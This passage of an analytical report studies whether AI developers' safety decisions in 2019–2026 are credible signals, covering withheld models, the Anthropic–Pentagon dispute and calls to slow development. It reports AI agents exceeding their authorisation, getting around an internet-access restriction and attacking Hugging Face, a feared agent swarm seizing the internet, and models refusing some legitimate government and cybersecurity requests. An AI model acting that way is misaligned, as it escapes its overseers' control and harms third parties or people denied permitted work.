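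A team at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could train GPT-2 further to write propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI's own detector recognised about 95 per cent of the full model's text, a rate the company considered too low for the detector to be used on its own. But OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of actual misuse.

Others soon built similar models despite the restriction. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a model more than five times as large. *How to Share Dangerous AI*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, notes that two graduate students at Brown University replicated GPT-2 that month without a background in language modelling. However, several developers copied OpenAI's caution, a more visible effect on competitors than most safety statements in this field have had. Hugging Face and a team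 from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington adopted staged releases, and AI21 Labs released only a small version of its own model.

OpenAI gave up very little money by holding back the full model, since it eventually released it for free. It mostly lost goodwill, because many researchers resented that it announced results without letting others check them.

### The delay of Claude

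Anthropic had a chatbot called Claude in 2022 but did not release it until March 2023, about four months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. The company said it wanted to avoid adding to the excitement about AI. Hardly anyone outside the industry had heard of Claude before its release, so Anthropic published little evidence about it during that period.

Imbrie, Daniels and Toner compared this delay with OpenAI's conduct in their CSET brief on costly signals. When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it published a system card, a document describing a model's tests and risks. Imbrie and colleagues thought the card was useful to researchers but did less to convince a wider audience that OpenAI cared about safety, because ChatGPT had overshadowed it. OpenAI had intended ChatGPT as a modest research preview. It used a model that OpenAI's customers already had, which presumably explains why the company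 did not publish similar tests for it. But ChatGPT's success alarmed competitors, who tried to speed up or avoid their safety reviews. Google created a "green lane" to release products faster.

"Decoding Intentions" argued that by waiting to release Claude until another company had a similar product, Anthropic showed that it was willing to avoid "frantic corner-cutting". The paper classed the lost revenue as an installment cost because the losses continued for as long as Anthropic waited.

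This reading is uncertain because nobody knows how much revenue Anthropic expected to lose. The decision is evidence of Anthropic's priorities only to the extent that the company expected to lose money by it, and in 2022 even OpenAI did not foresee how popular a chatbot would be. Anthropic may have thought the very large business it was giving up would be small.

The delay was also a poor predictor of Anthropic's later releases. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarises a critic's claim that Anthropic's leaders repeatedly gave investors and staff the impression that it would release only "second-best" models. Anthropic later released Claude 3 Opus and other models that it described as being at the frontier. If the critic is right about the impression investors and staff received, they mistook a single decision for a lasting commitment.

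### What the comparison cost Helen Toner

Toner was a director of OpenAI when CSET published the brief in October 2023. According to Futurism, which cited a *New York Times* report, Sam Altman wrote in an email that he had reprimanded her. He argued that the brief put the company at risk while the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, was investigating OpenAI over a data breach.

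Altman had some reason to complain. A director who publicly praises a competitor's safety record gives investigators something to quote, and she can raise the same concerns privately with the board. In Toner's defence, she wrote as a CSET researcher advising policymakers, and OpenAI's board existed to serve a nonprofit mission. She told the board that she wished she had phrased some things better.

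Altman then spoke to other directors individually about replacing Toner. According to The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*, which draws on a *New Yorker* article, some of them compared accounts and concluded that he had misrepresented their views. Altman reportedly accepted that he had been "ham-fisted" but denied trying to manipulate them. The board dismissed him on 17 November. He returned within five days, after staff and Microsoft pressed for his reinstatement, and Toner lost her board seat.

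Accounts differ on how much the paper contributed to all this. Toner said in a 2024 interview that the press had exaggerated its importance, and that the directors were already seriously discussing firing Altman when the argument began. Willison (2023) quotes the writer Gwern, who considered the paper a pretext. Gwern thought Altman wanted Toner gone because her departure would give him a temporary majority, which he could use to appoint friendly directors. The two accounts are compatible, since a paper that almost nobody had read could still give Altman a pretext for removing her.

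The dispute was still damaging in 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI came to trial. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* describes testimony from another former director, Tasha McCauley, about Altman misleading the board, and recounts that he misstated her intentions about removing Toner. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that Musk's lawyers cited Toner, among others, when they attacked Altman's credibility. The jury sided with OpenAI, according to KTVU's *Live updates*, but Musk's claims against the company did not depend on who had been honest about Toner.

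The comparison brought Toner a reprimand and an attempt to remove her, although she lost her seat mainly because she had voted to dismiss Altman. An outside organisation such as the Future of Life Institute can grade developers twice a year without facing anything similar, but it also knows less about them. People with inside knowledge of a developer usually depend on it for a position, pay or shares, and most of them will have noticed what happened to Toner after she published a few critical pages.

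### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic held back another model on 7 April 2026, this time very publicly. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reported that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Defenders could use this ability to repair software, but attackers could also use it to break in, so Anthropic gave access only to selected partners, for defensive work, in a programme called Project Glasswing. The partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation.

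Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the company to restrict the model, according to a footnote in the system card. Under that policy, Anthropic judged catastrophic risks to be low. The restriction applied only to outsiders, so the company gave up sales but could still use the model for its own research. Its staff had been using an early version since 24 February, after a 24-hour review of whether it might damage internal systems.

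Anthropic published far more evidence for Claude Mythos Preview than OpenAI had for GPT-2. The system card ran to 244 pages, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, another article in The Batch, and Anthropic had let government bodies and other outside groups test the model. The software flaws the model found were even better evidence, because the software's maintainers could check them. By 22 May, Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 flaws to maintainers, who had patched 97, according to figures relayed by WaveSpeed, a vendor of AI services. Anthropic gave this gap as its reason for continuing to hold the model back.

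Some observers suspected another reason for holding the model back, according to The Executive Brief's *Anthropic hid Mythos 5 limits on ML research*. They thought Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve such a large model to everyone, and could release a successor only after signing new deals for capacity. Anthropic had said from the start that it eventually wanted customers to use models of this class at scale.

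The successor, Claude Fable 5, went on general sale in June, nine weeks after the announcement. Less than three weeks before the release, only 6 per cent of the disclosed flaws had patches, so Anthropic can't have been waiting for maintainers to fix most of them. It must have been relying on new safeguards. mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos* explains how these work in Fable 5.1, released on 1 September. The model refuses high-risk requests about cybersecurity and the life sciences or passes them to a weaker model. Vetted organisations can use the same model with looser limits under the name Mythos 5.1. The original Preview remains available only to partners.

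### GPT-6.1 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon

On 28 September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had dropped plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra publicly in October (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). OpenAI held the model back because in internal tests it had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. The company had recently paused some training after one of its agents got around a restriction on internet access.

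The decision to hold back the model was awkward for OpenAI, which had just been advertising its progress on alignment. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* reports that OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September as its best-aligned model yet. On one internal test, the share of misaligned outcomes had fallen from 18.8 per cent with an earlier model to 3.4 per cent. OpenAI could keep selling GPT-6 Astra, so it gave up only the extra revenue that a better model would have brought. At least some outsiders soon gained access to a successor, since Gray Swan's tracker has now scored a GPT-6.2 Astra.

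Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and restricted access to it at first, as Business Today (2026) reported in *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*. The restriction alone is hardly evidence of caution, because software companies often start with a small group of users to find faults or avoid overloading their servers. It would be evidence if Google also named a danger, published the tests that revealed it, and made wider access depend on a safeguard.

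### Whether caution doubles as advertising

The main objection to reading these decisions as signs of caution is that a developer with no interest in safety might make them too. The argument goes as follows:

1. Outsiders can't measure a model they can't use, so they judge its power partly by how the developer treats it.
2. A developer that refuses to sell a model seems to believe that it is powerful, which is more persuasive than a boast.
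3. That impression is valuable, because it attracts investors, recruits and future customers.
4. The impression is worth more to the developer than the delay costs it.

If all four premises hold, holding a model back reveals nothing about whether the developer cares about safety.

The first premise is only partly true of Mythos Preview, because software maintainers could check some of what Anthropic claimed. The second also depends on evidence, because a developer could claim to be protecting the world from a mediocre model. The third is plausible. TPI Media Group carried a report that said awe at Mythos was good for Anthropic's business and would make the company more attractive if it went public. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, told Tom's Hardware that many in the industry sincerely hold their views about safety. But he added that companies like OpenAI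 and Anthropic have weak defences against cheaper competitors, which gives them a commercial reason to stress the danger.

The conclusion depends on the fourth premise. Suppose appearing powerful is worth 6 to any developer, and a careful one also values the harm it prevents at 5. If a developer would lose 4 from the delay, both careful and careless developers will hold the model back. If it would lose 9, only the careful one will, because it gains 6 + 5 − 9 = 2 while the careless one would lose 3 overall. Holding a model back is therefore evidence that a developer is careful only when it loses more from the delay than it gains from the publicity.

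Outsiders don't know these values, but the revenue a developer gives up is a rough guide to the cost. That cost can be considerable even when the delay is short. Tom's Hardware cites a Mozilla estimate from September 2026 that leading American models were only a little over four months ahead of open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. A nine-week delay would use up about half of that lead.

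Outside access to the evidence is also useful, provided the evidence concerns the model's danger. A developer that only wants publicity is happy for outsiders to confirm that its model is powerful, but it has less reason to let them publish results showing that its safeguards fail or that the model is no more dangerous than others already on sale. Outsiders also need to read beyond the summary. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that Anthropic had disclosed several declines in safety, but "quietly beneath a reassuring headline". Its researchers noted similar declines in OpenAI's documents.

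A developer's response to a rival releasing an equivalent model is harder to interpret. A careless developer will then release its own model because it is losing sales and no longer looks special, but a careful one may do the same because holding back prevents little harm once people can get the same abilities elsewhere. It helps to compare the response with the reason the developer gave for holding back. A rival's release removes that reason if the developer was waiting to avoid starting a race, but it should not make safeguards ready any sooner if the developer was waiting for those.

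| Model | How long the developer held it back | Revenue given up | Outside evidence | How the restriction ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Nine months | Almost none | Research partners studied it, and other groups rebuilt it | OpenAI followed its schedule, although larger models were already out |
| Claude | From 2022 to March 2023 | Possibly a great deal, but hard to foresee | Little at the time | Anthropic released it after ChatGPT |
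| Claude Mythos Preview | Nine weeks before a successor went on general sale | Nine weeks of sales, and some business since | Government and other testers, and patched flaws | Safeguards on the public version; fewer limits for vetted users |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI shelved the October release | The gain over GPT-6 Astra | None known for this version | A successor reached outside testers |

OpenAI's announcement that it was holding back GPT-2 is weak evidence of its priorities, because a careless developer could easily have made the same announcement. There is better evidence that OpenAI was sincere about the experiment. It warned from the start that others could copy the model, which is an odd thing to say if it wanted to seem uniquely powerful. It also published its partners' findings, even when they suggested that the full model was hardly more persuasive than the version released before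 it.

The argument that holding back a model is a form of advertising is weakest for Claude. Anthropic got little publicity while it waited, and it let a competitor define the market. Releasing Claude after ChatGPT came out also fits the reason Anthropic gave for the delay. The delay is probably the best evidence of restraint among these cases, but it only shows how Anthropic acted in 2022, when it was a small company and investors had not yet put tens of billions of dollars into it.

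The announcement of Mythos Preview fits both readings. The model attracted enormous attention, and Anthropic was selling a closely related model within nine weeks. Anthropic's later conduct somewhat supports the safety reading. Once that model was on sale, Anthropic kept refusing legitimate cybersecurity work from paying customers, which a company that wanted only publicity or was short of computing power would have had little reason to do. However, the restriction also creates a premium product for vetted organisations, so Anthropic may recover part of the revenue it loses.

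Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* points out that Anthropic's co-founders include Jack Clark, who made the public case for withholding GPT-2 when he was OpenAI's policy director, and Dario Amodei, who led the research team that built the model. A critic can conclude that they learned in 2019 how much attention a dangerous model attracts, but it is equally possible that they have held the same view of dangerous models for seven years. The history does not favour either explanation, because under both we would expect the same people to withhold another model.

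Anthropic has also kept models back without much publicity. According to Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the company's August 2026 report mentions two internal models that it does not expect to release widely, one of them somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. A few paragraphs in a long technical report do little to promote the company. They also don't demonstrate restraint, since a developer may keep its best model to itself to build the next one faster.

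Advertising also doesn't easily explain why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, because few customers want a model that goes beyond its instructions. But even a developer that cared little about safety might have shelved the model just to protect itself, as a chemical company might prevent explosions at its plants out of self-interest. OpenAI's agents had already broken into another company's systems that summer, and another incident could have led to lawsuits and regulation.

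Developers could make these decisions easier to judge by saying at the start what would end the restriction. Anthropic explained in May that too few of the flaws had patches, but did not say how many would be enough. If it had, or if it had published the test its safeguards had to pass, outsiders could have checked in June whether the model was ready or the company had become impatient.

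## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, and who rewards or punishes a public stand

In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US Department of Defense use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. The Pentagon cancelled its contracts with the company and tried to cut it off from every business that supplies the military. The government, customers, investors, staff and rival developers all reacted to the same refusal, so the dispute is unusually good evidence of who rewards or punishes a developer for taking a public position on safety.

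### The demand, the refusal and the sanction

The most detailed public account of the dispute is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The military's terms of use were looser than those for ordinary customers. They allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations but had always prohibited the two disputed uses.

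In autumn 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a similar clause for all the department's AI contracts. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) says is normally reserved for companies tied to foreign adversaries. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

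Amodei replied publicly on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, giving the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March, under two laws.

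Amodei knew the threatened penalty when he refused, which makes the refusal stronger evidence of Anthropic's priorities than a published principle would be. Under Spence's condition, the strength of that evidence depends on whether a developer that didn't care about these uses would also have refused. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. The deal reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a leaked staff memo, so the two companies may have disagreed both about which protections work and about how much to sacrifice for them. Anthropic may also have expected public sympathy or a court victory to offset some of the loss.

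### Whether a supplier may limit lawful military use

The government's first argument is that a company claims authority nobody voted to give it when it adds its own conditions on what the military may do. Congress and the courts decide what the military may lawfully do, and elected leaders and their appointees decide how it fights. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power" over military operations.

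The second argument is that a commander who depends on software in combat needs to know that it will reliably carry out any lawful task. Emil Michael, the official who negotiated with Amodei, said Anthropic had suggested that the Pentagon call the company in real time to request an exception to one of its limits. Claude had also refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The conservative site PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) says that refused government requests involved threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages describing violence.

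Anthropic replied that it understood the military makes military decisions and that it had never objected to a particular operation. It believed Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing surveillance law did not anticipate what AI makes possible. The health agency had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with it to solve the problem. Amodei also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

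That offer is a good answer to the charge that Anthropic sought a veto, because a supplier that helps its customer leave cannot block what the customer does next. The answer would be weaker if every leading developer imposed the same limits, since the military could not avoid them by switching. But Hegseth told Anthropic that many other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns. The government's arguments justify buying from one of those vendors, which Lin accepted it was free to do. They are a much weaker justification for stopping a military contractor from using Claude in unrelated civilian work.

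The government's conduct was also hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage. Hegseth had threatened to declare Anthropic either a danger or essential to national security. On 4 March, five days after Hegseth called his decision final, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft contract and wrote that the two sides were "very close here". Agencies were later arranging to use Claude Mythos Preview, and according to Freedom Bunker, the military used Anthropic's models in the Iran war after the talks collapsed.

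However, a department can reasonably need a tool while distrusting its maker, and replacing software in classified systems takes time. The Pentagon did later replace it. In September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) described a fast-tracked migration, and in November Michael said that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities". The effort the Pentagon put into switching is evidence that it really wanted models without Anthropic's restrictions, but not that officials believed Anthropic would sabotage them.

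### Why two courts reached opposite results

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March, because challenges under the two laws go to different courts.

| | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on military procurement | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Does the supplier need a bad motive? | Yes | No, according to the majority |
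| Was the Pentagon punishing speech? | Yes | No, it was responding to refused contract terms |
| Outcome | Judge Lin blocked the measures in March and ruled them unlawful on 27 August | Two of three judges upheld Anthropic's exclusion on 25 September |

Lin relied heavily on the government's own explanation, a four-page memorandum by Michael. Michael wrote that the risk from Anthropic had grown partly because the company was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government argued that it would have assessed the same risk if Anthropic had refused in private. Lin was not persuaded, because the restrictions had been in place for two years without anyone treating them as a security risk, and the record did not mention a supply chain risk until the disagreement became public.

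The appeals court judges did not dispute that Anthropic meant well. For the majority, the law depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). It was enough that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude not to perform tasks the department considered necessary. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the law also required malicious intent, according to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). She wrote that it does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

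The majority's reading gives developers a reason to be less open, because a developer that publishes a precise list of what its model will not do also gives the government evidence for excluding it. Vague limits would provide less evidence, but they would also make it harder for the public to hold the developer to its commitments. Hiding the limits would carry a different risk, because officials who discovered them later would have better grounds for distrust than they had with Anthropic.

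On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). On 18 November, the government opposed the request (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to a rehearing, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, but the ruling does not bar Claude from the rest of the government.

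### Consumers and business customers

Consumers seem to have rewarded Anthropic quickly. Amodei told employees that the public and the media saw the company as "the heroes" and that Claude had reached second place in the app store. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit's *Order* (2026) of 8 April quotes this remark and a trade publication's suggestion that the lost $200 million might be the best marketing money in Silicon Valley.

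The dispute probably caused much of that rise, because the burst of news coverage and the high ranking came so close together. But an app's rank shows only how its downloads compare with those of other apps at the time, not how many people paid, kept using the app, or cancelled a subscription with a competitor. Downloading a free app also takes little more effort than telling a pollster that you admire the company.

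Public approval could plausibly make up for a developer's loss of one contract, but it would be much less likely to make up for a government campaign against the developer's other business. The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year. At $20 a month each, roughly 417,000 additional subscribers would replace that revenue. Anthropic told the San Francisco court, however, that the full set of sanctions could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Replacing even $2 billion in a year would take more than 8 million additional subscribers.

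Business customers were much more worried. More than a hundred contacted Anthropic to express what the company called "deep fear, confusion, and doubt" about being associated with it. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, and military contractors began reviewing their dependence on Claude. The sanctions clearly caused these reactions, which came before Lin blocked them in late March. The figure in the billions is less certain, because it was Anthropic's own forecast of what would happen if the full sanctions stayed in force.

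A contractor that fully agreed with Amodei about weapons still had reason to leave if it feared losing its own government work, so these customers were not necessarily judging Anthropic's position. In his post, Hegseth threatened far more business than the designation legally covered. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, government lawyers later told the court that contractors could use Claude for work outside the Pentagon, and even as a general tool for writing military software. The announcement had already frightened people by then. In November, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), from the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, still warned that contractors relying on Claude faced legal risk and disruption.

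Statements that Anthropic meant for one audience could also hurt it with another. On 5 March, Amodei publicly reassured customers that the designation would not affect the "vast majority" of them. In April, the appeals court cited that reassurance and the app store ranking when it refused to suspend the exclusion while the case continued. The judges considered the company's likely loss "relatively contained". Amodei had also called the Pentagon's statements "just straight up lies", which the judges cited as a sign of how far the relationship had deteriorated. In November, a think tank aligned with Trump used Anthropic's own warnings about the dangers of AI to support the Pentagon, as Foretek (2026) reported in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*.

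### Investors, staff and rival developers

Some investors contacted Anthropic with concerns in March, but others supported it in court, including the Nathan Cummings Foundation, Omidyar Network and Investor Advocates for Social Justice. These organisations invest partly for social reasons, so their support is weak evidence of what ordinary shareholders wanted.

A better test of ordinary investors came on 19 November, when Anthropic first sold shares to the public. It raised $81.3 billion, more than any other company had raised in an initial public offering, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. The shares sold for $83 and closed the first day at $97.17. The exclusion from military work clearly had not made Anthropic unattractive to investors. But the sale cannot show whether the refusal raised or lowered the company's value, because revenue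 was already growing fast before the dispute and Anthropic released several models between February and November.

The share price is just as poor a guide to the effect of Michael's television interview on 20 November, in which he said Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk. The shares had already fallen from a high of $115.10 to $97.17 the day before he spoke. They approached their original price of $83 on the morning of the interview, and the political commentator Steve Bannon complained about the timing.

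Staff at rival companies took Anthropic's side more openly than their employers did. In March, employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the appeals court. In the San Francisco case, 38 employees of major AI companies argued that the sanctions would discourage experts from debating how people might misuse AI. Signing such a brief is a modest risk for someone whose employer wants military contracts. The briefs show that some staff cared about the dispute, but not that anyone changed jobs because of it.

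Rival developers could gain business from Anthropic's exclusion because the Pentagon needed replacements, but they also had reason to fear that the government could do the same to them. Four technology trade associations filed a joint brief supporting Anthropic, while OpenAI took a Pentagon contract. A developer could profit from Anthropic's refusal while hoping for a court ruling that protected everyone's right to refuse.

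### What recruits tell the companies they turn down

Amodei believes that recruits can spread good practices to competitors. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay published in November, describes how this works:

1. Anthropic becomes known for a responsible practice, which he calls X.
2. Some candidates choose Anthropic over other companies because of X.
3. Amodei asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason.
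4. After hearing this from a few candidates, those companies become much more interested in X.

He writes that the last step happens "almost without fail", and that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. The mechanism is attractive because it requires no law or agreement between competitors. Even a company that cares only about profit will adopt X if it expects missing out on good researchers to cost more than X would.

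A recruit's decision is stronger evidence than the recruit's stated reason. Turning down a competitor may mean giving up money or status, but citing X as the reason takes no more effort than citing salary or location. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes thezvi, likes the mechanism but worries about the stated reasons. Candidates have to fit Anthropic's culture to work there, so they may cite X because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. The companies they turn down may then get a false impression of how much X matters.

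Suppose a competitor loses 100 recruits to Anthropic. Only 20 chose Anthropic because of X, but 60 say they did. If each lost recruit costs the competitor 1 and adopting X would cost it 40, the competitor will adopt X expecting to save 60, but will save only 20. Exaggeration therefore increases the pressure to adopt X at first, but competitors will eventually learn to discount what recruits say, and may abandon X when their hiring improves less than they expected.

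Amodei could reply that he makes the request only after a candidate has accepted, when there is no longer a job to win. This only weakens the objection, because the candidate may already have praised X in interviews and the request now comes from their new chief executive. Comparing how often candidates accepted competing offers before and after a company adopted a practice would give more independent evidence. Researchers could also ask recruits anonymously for their reasons, without mentioning safety first.

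Amodei's view has some support from outside Anthropic. Jan Leike described the same incentive at OpenAI when he called its Superalignment team an effective way to retain staff. But OpenAI got that benefit by promising computing power that, by most accounts, the team never received. Recruits can see what a company announces, but they often learn only after joining whether it follows through. Amodei's mechanism should therefore work best for practices that candidates can check before accepting an offer, such as a published policy or a refused contract.

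Even when a commitment spreads among competitors, in what Amodei calls a "race to the top," companies may not fully carry it out. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI then made the same commitment. Mowshowitz welcomed both but reports that the companies have not given the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. Nothing indicates that recruits brought about this commitment.

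### When an audience's punishment works

The repeated-game model does not explain why anyone would detect and punish a broken promise. An individual customer has little reason to do either. Checking a developer's conduct takes time, a competing product may be worse, and one cancelled subscription will not change a company's policy.

A journalist can investigate once on behalf of everyone, but will do so only if a story is likely enough to justify the work. Suppose a developer gains 30 by quietly dropping a safety rule and loses 100 in business if a journalist exposes it. An investigation costs the journalist 1, and a successful one is worth 5. The developer will break the rule if journalists never investigate, but journalists will stop investigating if developers never break rules. In this situation, which game theorists call an inspection game, neither side can gain by changing its behaviour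 when the journalist investigates 30 per cent of the time and the developer breaks the rule 20 per cent of the time.

| Change | How often the journalist investigates | How often the developer breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 20% |
| Exposure costs the developer 200 instead of 100 | 15% | 20% |
| An investigation costs the journalist 0.5 instead of 1 | 30% | 10% |

A developer that would lose less than 30 from exposure would always break the rule here, so customers' anger matters up to that point. Beyond it, angrier customers don't make the developer behave better. The journalist can deter the developer with fewer investigations, so investigations fall and the rate of breaches stays the same. Making breaches easier to find then helps more, for example by protecting employees who speak out or by having an outside organisation grade every developer.

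Both sides of the Pentagon dispute stated their positions in public, so detection was not difficult. Each audience's response depended on whether it had an alternative. The Pentagon could exclude Anthropic from classified work because other developers were willing to take its place. The government was much less strict about Mythos Preview, which could find and fix software flaws that defenders urgently wanted to repair. Michael himself called the model "a separate national security moment". Consumers could switch between chatbots in minutes, but they can return just as easily once the dispute is no longer in the news.

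The punishment also has to depend on the conduct it is supposed to discourage. Consumers who downloaded Claude because Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms gave other developers a reason to refuse too. Business customers left because they feared the government, which gave developers a reason to avoid offending whichever administration is in power. A different administration might punish a developer for accepting the terms Anthropic refused, and the same fear would then lead those customers to leave that developer.

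Finally, the audiences that care about safety have to matter enough to the developer, compared with those that don't. A company that earns most of its money from consumers and competes hard for researchers has more to gain from a popular refusal than one that depends on government contracts. Anthropic could afford to lose the Pentagon's business partly because it had many other customers. A smaller developer with the same convictions might have accepted the terms, or gone out of business after refusing them.

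## The calls to slow AI development in 2026, and the delays that followed

The Pentagon decided the consequences of Anthropic's refusal, but AI developers who called for slower development later in 2026 mostly chose for themselves how much to give up. Publishing an essay required almost no sacrifice, while stopping a training run delayed a product. Essays and delays often came close together, so it helps to list them separately.

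| Date in 2026 | What developers or their staff said | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| June | Anthropic called for a coordinated slowdown | Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 four days later |
| July | Employees published the letter "Pacing the Frontier" | – |
| August | OpenAI and Anthropic explained why they had paused | Each stopped some of its training for a few weeks |
| 12 September | Amodei called for a slower pace, and several rivals agreed | Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by November |
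| Late September | OpenAI reported another security failure | OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models |
| 22 November | Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI proposed shared capability thresholds | – |
| 30 November | Amodei published a second essay, and Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published their own | Anthropic postponed its next model and moved staff to safety work |

### The summer's appeals and pauses

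On 5 June, Anthropic published a paper calling for a coordinated slowdown among frontier developers. The company warned that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves, could outpace society's ability to manage the risks. Tom's Hardware reported that Anthropic would slow down only if rivals at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Anthropic argued that a halt by one company would only change who leads. The Next Web notes that it released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. The release was consistent with Anthropic's condition, but that condition also meant the company did not have to do anything until a rival acted.

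The letter "Pacing the Frontier" came from employees of AI developers in July. An employee who signs such a letter against the employer's wishes risks a promotion or a job, so the signature is evidence of real concern, though weaker evidence once the employer agrees with the letter. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), by 1 September the frontier companies had settled on "pacing" as a milder word for slowing down and had jointly signed a letter of that name.

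By then, OpenAI and Anthropic had stopped some training because of what their own models had done. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused one kind of training for its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's pause lasted several weeks. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that the company's pause followed two incidents involving its models, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions.

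Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing new features. Each reassigned team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its old job. Such criteria are more useful than a fixed number of weeks because the pause then lasts until the necessary work is done.

Anthropic disclosed its pause after it had lost the training time, so it could no longer back out. That makes the pause stronger evidence than a promise. But fear of lawsuits could also explain both pauses and OpenAI's later decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. The pauses did not interrupt sales. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, within days of disclosing its pause, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra the same month.

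Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra at that time.

### Amodei's first essay and the embedded evaluators

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was that he thought a swarm of agents as badly aligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could have caused catastrophic damage. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked machines.

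He had not supported earlier calls for a pause. He argued that developers would have had little use for extra time in 2023, because the models were too weak to show how a dangerous AI system might behave. Current models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study these problems directly. He thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if they used it for alignment.

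Amodei proposed three steps, which developers and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier developer gives a team of embedded evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes such agreements difficult.
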